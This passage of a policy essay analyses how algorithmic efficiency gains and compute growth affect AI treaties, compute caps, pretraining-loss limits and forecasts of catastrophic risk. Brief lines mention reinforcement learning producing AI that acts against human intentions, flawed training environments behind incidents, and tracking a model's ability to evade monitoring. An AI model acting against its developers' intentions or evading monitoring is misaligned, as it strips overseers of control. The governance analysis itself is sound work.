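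To enforce the cap, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The treaty also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues call "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a cap would fail without such restrictions. At the threefold yearly efficiency gain they assume, the largest cluster that governments can safely ignore shrinks to a third of its size every year. At the 20-fold rate that Scher estimated separately for catch-up progress, it would shrink to a twentieth. Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer alone reduced compute requirements 7.2-fold, about two years of progress at the threefold rate, and another such jump could undermine the treaty with little warning. Someone might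 also develop a kind of AI other than deep learning that needs far less compute.

### How a cap wears out

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, one of Scher's co-authors, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. As algorithms become more efficient, governments first have to lower a cap on training, and eventually dangerous runs fit on clusters too small to monitor.

Suppose a dangerous capability needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today. Sixteen chips that each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second would perform about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in a year.

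| Efficiency gain per year | Time until the run fits under the $10^{24}$ cap | Time until 16 chips can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 7.2 years | 9.7 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

Lowering the cap works only between the two dates, which are about a year and a half apart if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and less than five months apart if it improves 60-fold a year. At the threefold rate, an unexpected tenfold gain in efficiency brings both dates forward by 2.1 years if the method behind it spreads. A tenfold increase in the leading developers' compute does not bring either date forward.

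Barnett also rates how easily governments could reverse each development. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse. By his ratings, an unexpected gain in algorithmic efficiency does more lasting damage than an unexpected increase in the number of chips.

But he also puts the training of a catastrophically dangerous model in the "almost impossible" category, and a compute surprise can lead to such training just as easily. A frontier model may need 10,000 or more chips to train and only a few to run. The parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, and training leaves many copies on different machines. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. If extra compute let one developer train a dangerous model before any treaty existed,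 governments would have to monitor everyone who could run it, which is much harder than monitoring training.

Losing the option of a cap should add more to a risk estimate the more likely governments were to use it. Suppose the first illustrative forecaster thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that governments will agree on a cap, and that a workable cap would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points. Unexpected efficiency gains that make the cap unworkable would then add 0.4 points to her estimate. If she thought agreement was 50 per cent likely, they would add 2 points, as much as the whole difference she attributes to misuse. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet.

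### Restricting research

Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but he expects enforcement to be hard. Officials could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. That fails if the researchers move to a country that won't cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may not let them into a classified research programme either. Enforcement is easier because few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues put the number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so a government would struggle to recruit many of the best for a secret project without anyone noticing. If AI systems learn to do the research, limits on human researchers will achieve much less.

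Restrictions have drawbacks even when they work. In an online discussion of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, one critic called for rules like those on nuclear weapons research, with security clearances and criminal penalties for sharing methods. Chinese officials and researchers would work in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. One of the scenario's authors replied that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and developers' safety claims. Another participant pointed out that both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method found under this system and either could then use it in secret. The more efficient the method, the less a compute cap protects against that kind of cheating.

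### If the gains depend on scale

Forethought argues in its notes on scale-dependent algorithms that a hard cap may stay effective for longer than the treaty's designers assume. A cap keeps training runs from growing, so scale-dependent methods stop becoming more valuable. If algorithmic efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year, the rate implied by Forethought's estimate for small runs of fixed size, the dangerous run in the table would take 7.2 years to fit under the cap instead of 4.2. Governments would then have less need to restrict research.

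The argument is reasonable, but the 1.9-fold figure is a weak basis for a treaty. It describes training runs of $10^{18}$ FLOP, a millionth of the proposed cap, and leaves out gains from better data and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's progress in 2025 with little extra training compute suggests that gains can come faster. However, part of that progress may have come from distilling stronger models, and a worldwide cap would prevent developers from training new ones to distil.

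Forethought also concludes that restraining research while compute grows will work less well than expected. That is a problem for *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The two governments slow algorithmic progress while the largest training runs grow from $10^{26}$ FLOP to $10^{32}$ FLOP by 2035.

One difficulty is that large runs make good methods easier to spot. Suppose an undiscovered method gives a 64-fold gain at $10^{26}$ FLOP, and its gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At $10^{32}$ FLOP the gain is 4,096-fold. Someone who stumbled on the method but implemented it badly enough to lose nine-tenths of the gain would see a 6-fold improvement at the smaller scale and a 410-fold one at the larger. Forethought similarly argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a terrible version would easily beat the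 older designs on today's clusters.

The plan partly addresses this by allowing the two sides to destroy the chips built under the deal if it breaks down. Researchers would still know the methods, which would have spread widely because the plan requires frontier developers to publish their research. But a scale-dependent method loses much of its value without those chips. On the same invented numbers, its gain would fall from 4,096-fold back to 64-fold.

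A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, would rather do nearly the reverse, and heavily restrict the supply of compute while letting research on algorithms continue. The staff member thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. If Forethought is right about scale, restricting compute is the better option, because a shortage of chips would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. Nobody has tested whether it would slow discovery enough.

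### Unused methods and idle chips

A limit on training can also create an algorithmic overhang, a buildup of methods that a company's researchers have discovered but that it is not yet allowed to use. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn of this in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

Suppose a developer's largest run is $10^{26}$ FLOP when governments pause frontier training for a year. Its researchers continue with small experiments and make their training methods ten times as efficient. The first run after the pause, using the same compute as the last, therefore has an effective compute of $10^{27}$ FLOP, a tenfold increase in a single run. Without the pause, the developer might have trained four models over that year, each with about 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before, and evaluators could have studied them in turn.

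The new model also arrives no later than it would have without the pause, because a run that starts in month 12 uses the methods known in month 12 either way. The pause gives safety researchers a year in which no more capable models appear, but progress returns to its old path as soon as the first run finishes. This assumes that researchers can find tenfold gains without any large runs. If many gains depend on scale, they would find fewer during a pause.

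A limit on compute can leave hardware idle in the same way. Suppose the developer's methods don't change, but its clusters grow tenfold during the year while the limit holds its training runs at $10^{26}$ FLOP. The next table adds a rival outside the agreement that can use up to $10^{25}$ FLOP.

| | Developer's effective compute after the limit ends | Rival's effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| No change during the year | $10^{26}$ | $10^{25}$ |
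| Methods improve tenfold and stay secret | $10^{27}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| Methods improve tenfold and leak | $10^{27}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| Hardware grows tenfold | $10^{27}$ | $10^{25}$ |

The developer makes the same jump in the last three cases. The rival gains only if the methods leak, and it can then match the best permitted models with a tenth of the compute, even during the pause. Governments can also count idle chips, so they know roughly how large the jump will be and can reduce it by limiting chip production, but only the developer knows how good its unused methods are.

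Larsen and colleagues don't think overhang is a decisive objection to slowing down. Overhang makes a limit harmful on balance only if the damage from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Governments might also keep the limit in place, or lift it gradually. In the example, they could allow effective compute to grow 1.8-fold each quarter, which would spread the tenfold jump over a year. This would require a limit that counts better methods as well as compute.

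### Limits on pretraining loss

Governments could base the limit on pretraining loss, which falls whether a developer uses more compute or better methods. Suppose they set it at the loss that current methods reach with $10^{26}$ FLOP. If methods become ten times as efficient, a developer would reach that loss at $10^{25}$ FLOP and have to stop. Under a compute cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP, the developer could keep training until it reached the equivalent of $10^{27}$ FLOP with current methods. A commentator quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone for this reason.

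Pachocki proposed common limits on training when he published OpenAI's loss figures (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This might be a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Developers would then set the next limit.

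Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Cotra and Denain found that loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. At the recent pace, loss would fall from 0.76, the level of the OpenAI model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace. Developers may therefore have little time to agree to cap or pace training.

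Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected to using loss on its own. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) sets out his three reasons.

- Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
- Developers can easily game the measure. By changing how they train a model, they could make its loss worse without making the model any less capable.
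- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan also notes, according to Lorica, that companies could use the delay to find better training methods, which would create an algorithmic overhang.

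In an extreme example of gaming from Larsen and colleagues, a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on that text is infinite and it never reaches the limit. Auditors would notice this at once. Subtler cases are harder because a company might have good reasons to change its tokenizer or train its model to predict several tokens at a time, and either change could affect the score.

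Differences between tokenizers make loss per token hard to compare across developers, even if they all report it honestly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make its models look closer to a common limit. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this problem.

The reinforcement learning objection is more serious. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems without crossing the limit. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow progress somewhat and the industry could add other limits later. They would support it more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan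 also wants developers to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

A loss limit does little to restrict who can train powerful models. It treats the two kinds of surprise alike for the few companies that submit their models for measurement. After a tenfold efficiency gain, however, many more developers could reach and pass the limit, and a developer that wanted to evade the rule wouldn't report its loss. Governments would still have to find that developer's chips, and it would need only a tenth as many as before.

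### Rules on how companies use their chips

The AI Futures Project has also proposed ways to slow American developers without limiting the size or loss of any single training run. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes one option, in which a company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety work that it publishes. That leaves 5 per cent for everything else, including research on more capable models.

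Efficiency gains weaken this rule too. If methods become ten times as efficient, 5 per cent of the chips can do what 50 per cent did before. Lifland and colleagues therefore propose that the government measure capabilities directly and adjust the percentages.

Another of their options would bar companies from using a model to automate AI research until some time after it finished training, perhaps nine months. A sudden advance, whether from compute or better methods, would then take nine months to start speeding up research. They add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This would weaken the access effect.

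### Preparing for the spread of capabilities

Helen Toner instead proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads, to prepare for that capability. Governments could, for example, screen DNA orders without monitoring anyone's chips or research. An unexpected gain in efficiency can make a compute cap unenforceable. It also shortens the buffer, but it doesn't make the preparations useless.

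Scher and colleagues reply that defence will sometimes be too difficult. They say biological weapons may be impossible to defend against at a reasonable cost, and attackers may have capable AI before defenders finish securing critical software. Superintelligence might also produce entirely new weapons. The reply is strong where the danger is superintelligence itself, since nobody knows what to prepare for, but weaker for threats that governments already understand and have done little about.

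Caps and preparation also complement each other more than this exchange suggests. A cap that slowed efficiency gains from 3-fold to 1.9-fold a year would give defenders three more years before a 100-fold gain put a dangerous capability within reach of small actors. The cap would also deny defenders more capable models, which matters a good deal for finding software flaws but very little for screening DNA orders.

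## Surveys and forecasts

Whether governments choose caps or preparation, they need to estimate when dangerous capabilities will arrive and how likely those capabilities are to cause a catastrophe. Researchers have asked thousands of people about both, usually separately. No major survey or forecasting panel seems to have asked how the risk of catastrophe would differ between fast progress from efficiency and equally fast progress from compute.

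### What AI researchers said about compute and algorithms

One survey compared algorithmic progress and compute as causes of past AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, in October 2023, with a response rate of 15 per cent. Some of them estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

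Respondents thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least. They considered all five inputs important, but their answers varied widely. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered 0 or 100 per cent.

The ranking is weak evidence that compute mattered more than efficiency, because the questions didn't describe changes of equal size. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), whose wording changed little in 2023, asked people to imagine that hardware costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, which removes a factor of 4. For algorithms, it asked them to imagine half as much progress, perhaps with conceptual insights half as frequent. If efficiency improved threefold a year for ten years, the total gain was about 59,000-fold.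 Halving that on a logarithmic scale leaves a 243-fold gain, which removes a factor of 243. Anyone thinking in terms of effective compute should therefore have ranked algorithms far above hardware costs.

The sample answers may also have influenced respondents. The hardware question offered 75 and 20 per cent as examples, while the algorithms question offered only 20. The examples can't explain the whole ranking, because the question on researcher effort offered 50 and 20 per cent and its answers were also among the lowest. Another problem is that training compute grew mainly because developers spent more, and the survey counted that spending under funding.

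The survey is also old by the standards of the field. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, but an OpenAI model was producing groundbreaking mathematics about three years after the survey. The respondents answered before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so their ranking is weak evidence of what has driven progress since.

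### Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of when developers could afford to train transformative AI, or AI that would transform the world economy. She estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, using comparisons with biology such as the computation done by a human brain. She then forecast how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement, how quickly compute would get cheaper, and how much developers would spend.

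*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the assumptions in the biological anchors model with those of superforecasters in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Assumption | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
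| Time for spending on the largest training run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, although their figure covers only image recognition up to 2030. They were much more pessimistic about compute. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050, while her model with the superforecasters' inputs gives about 2090. Their forecast of slower growth in spending accounts for more of the gap than any other input. That forecast looked wrong early on, because by 2023 developers had already spent more on a single training run than the $35 million the superforecasters expected by the end of 2024.

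Cotra's assumption about algorithms implies that efficiency improves 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold a year. She said she had spent very little time on it. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for image recognition was 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI's more recent best guess is tenfold. Cotra was forecasting an average for 2025 to 2100, so her figure could still prove right if progress slows enough, but it was far too low for the first years.

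Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. Erdil and Besiroglu published their estimate four months later, so it can hardly have been the reason. Hadshar records several changes on the compute side. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the ones Cotra had used as a reference, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental prices she had assumed, and developers were using about half of their chips' theoretical speed instead of a third. In the other direction, she became less confident that anyone would spend a billion dollars on a training run by 2025.

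Cotra's approach also shows that we can infer little about the source of progress from a forecast date. The table below assumes that transformative AI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest training run. The first row uses rates close to Cotra's, the second raises efficiency growth to 2.5-fold a year, and the third raises compute growth to its recent rate of 4.5-fold a year.

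| Compute growth per year | Efficiency gain per year | Years until transformative AI | Size of the training run (today's largest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.74-fold | 1.26-fold | 17.6 | 17,000 |
| 1.74-fold | 2.52-fold | 9.3 | 180 |
| 4.5-fold | 1.26-fold | 8.0 | 160,000 |

Either change roughly halves the wait. But the first transformative system needs a training run nearly 900 times as large if the cause is compute rather than efficiency, and far fewer organisations could copy it. Someone who knows only that the expected date is about nine years earlier can't tell which case applies.

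### The AI Futures Project's 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the milestone was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). All three assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. They were also very uncertain, and Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

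Their preferred method extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the speed-up minus one was doubling every five months. The time remaining was therefore

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. This measures how useful AI is for research without asking whether it became useful through better methods or larger training runs. The project's full model does treat software progress and compute as separate inputs, but it combines them into effective compute before predicting what AI can do.

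The forecasters had reasons to expect surprises from both sources. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in training compute to slow, as they wrote in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds that the model's compute data was from December 2025, and that Halstead now expected more investment in AI than he had before. He also mentioned a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that might produce above-trend progress in 2026. That would fit gw's later suggestion that OpenAI had accumulated improvements it couldn't use for two years.

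The November update is the only one of the three that rests mainly on an estimate of why progress sped up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, based on METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of Anthropic's twofold acceleration. The figure of 1.7 matches 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November.

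All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments slow AI development. Reaching this milestone means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at only 50 per cent.

The cause of the acceleration matters less for when the milestone arrives than for what follows, since AI-assisted research could keep accelerating progress afterwards. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounted for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, AI's contribution was below 1.4-fold. A simple extrapolation of the recent pace, with no further acceleration from automation, still puts the milestone in July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty is handled. With an assumed 1.7-fold speedup from AI today, the full model gives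 February 2027. Part of that difference comes from the model's higher estimate of how good AI already is at choosing research directions.

Lifland and colleagues worry about losing control of such a system and about who could get access to it. They don't think companies are on track to make it safe, and they think China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights. A stolen recipe is more valuable if the progress came from algorithmic efficiency, because the thief needs less compute to use it.

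### Panels on fast progress

The closest thing to a risk estimate for each source comes from a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

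| Median forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme societal events | over 18% | below 0.5% |

The extreme events included a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. Both groups thought such events more likely if AI progress accelerated. Their estimates rose by similar proportions, so a large gap remained between them. If acceleration doubled everyone's estimate, for example, an estimate of 20 per cent would become 40 per cent and one of 0.4 per cent would become 0.8 per cent. Disagreement about the baseline risk can therefore matter much more than disagreement about how much acceleration adds to it.

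The participants considered the sources of progress separately when they forecast how likely acceleration was. Both groups thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate greatly and that post-training was the most likely part to speed up. But their risk estimates were conditional only on total effective compute, so the same estimate applies whatever the source of the acceleration. Suppose training compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 13.5-fold. At triple the pace, three years of growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow about 2,500-fold. This could happen if efficiency grew about 550-fold or if compute grew about 820-fold, with the other staying on trend.

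Participants thought that acceleration would probably come from software, so their conditional risk estimates mostly describe a software-driven acceleration. The estimates are almost no guide to how worried participants would be if compute were the cause. The experts also generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that developers had built artificial general intelligence, so their answers may reflect how capable AI had become more than what caused the acceleration. METR treats the results as no more than suggestive because there were only 18 participants, some of whom disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

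Surveys of larger panels have mostly covered other topics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. The first three covered the overall pace of AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social impact. In a later survey on AI research, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

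Cotra was similarly surprised in 2026, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January she forecast that the best model's time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by December. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous best model, though the measurement was very imprecise. Both surprises concern test results, which don't show whether better methods or more compute produced them.

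### Earlier dates and the risk of catastrophe

Between 2022 and 2023, the AI researchers' combined forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. But Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment stayed at 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent for a version of the question that specified loss of control over AI. The surveys asked different samples of people, and fewer than 170 answered each of these questions in 2022, so a modest change could have gone undetected.

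A person's timeline for human-level AI is also a poor guide to their forecasting accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 results about as well as people who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about what AI with those scores could do in the world.

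Surveys are more useful for showing which dangers people have in mind. In 2023, 73 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same share said so of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Efficiency gains would worsen the first danger if they spread, and concentrated compute could worsen the second. The answers don't show which danger respondents thought more likely, because a danger can deserve concern for its probability or its severity.

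In the same survey, about 35 per cent of respondents said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 per cent said faster progress would. But they were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which excludes the main difference between an efficiency surprise and a compute surprise.

A survey could measure that difference directly. Participants would estimate the risk of catastrophe if effective compute grew ten times more than they expected over two years, first with all the extra growth coming from better methods, then with all of it coming from larger clusters. They would answer separately for misuse, loss of control and seizure of power, and for published and secret methods. Their estimates could replace the 14 and 11 per cent that the first illustrative forecaster assumed.

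The answers would still need careful reading, because people tend to add their own details to a hypothetical situation. Someone asked to imagine a sudden tenfold increase in clusters might assume that a government had started a crash programme, and include the risk of war in their answer. Researchers would have to tell participants who built the clusters, or at least ask what they had assumed.
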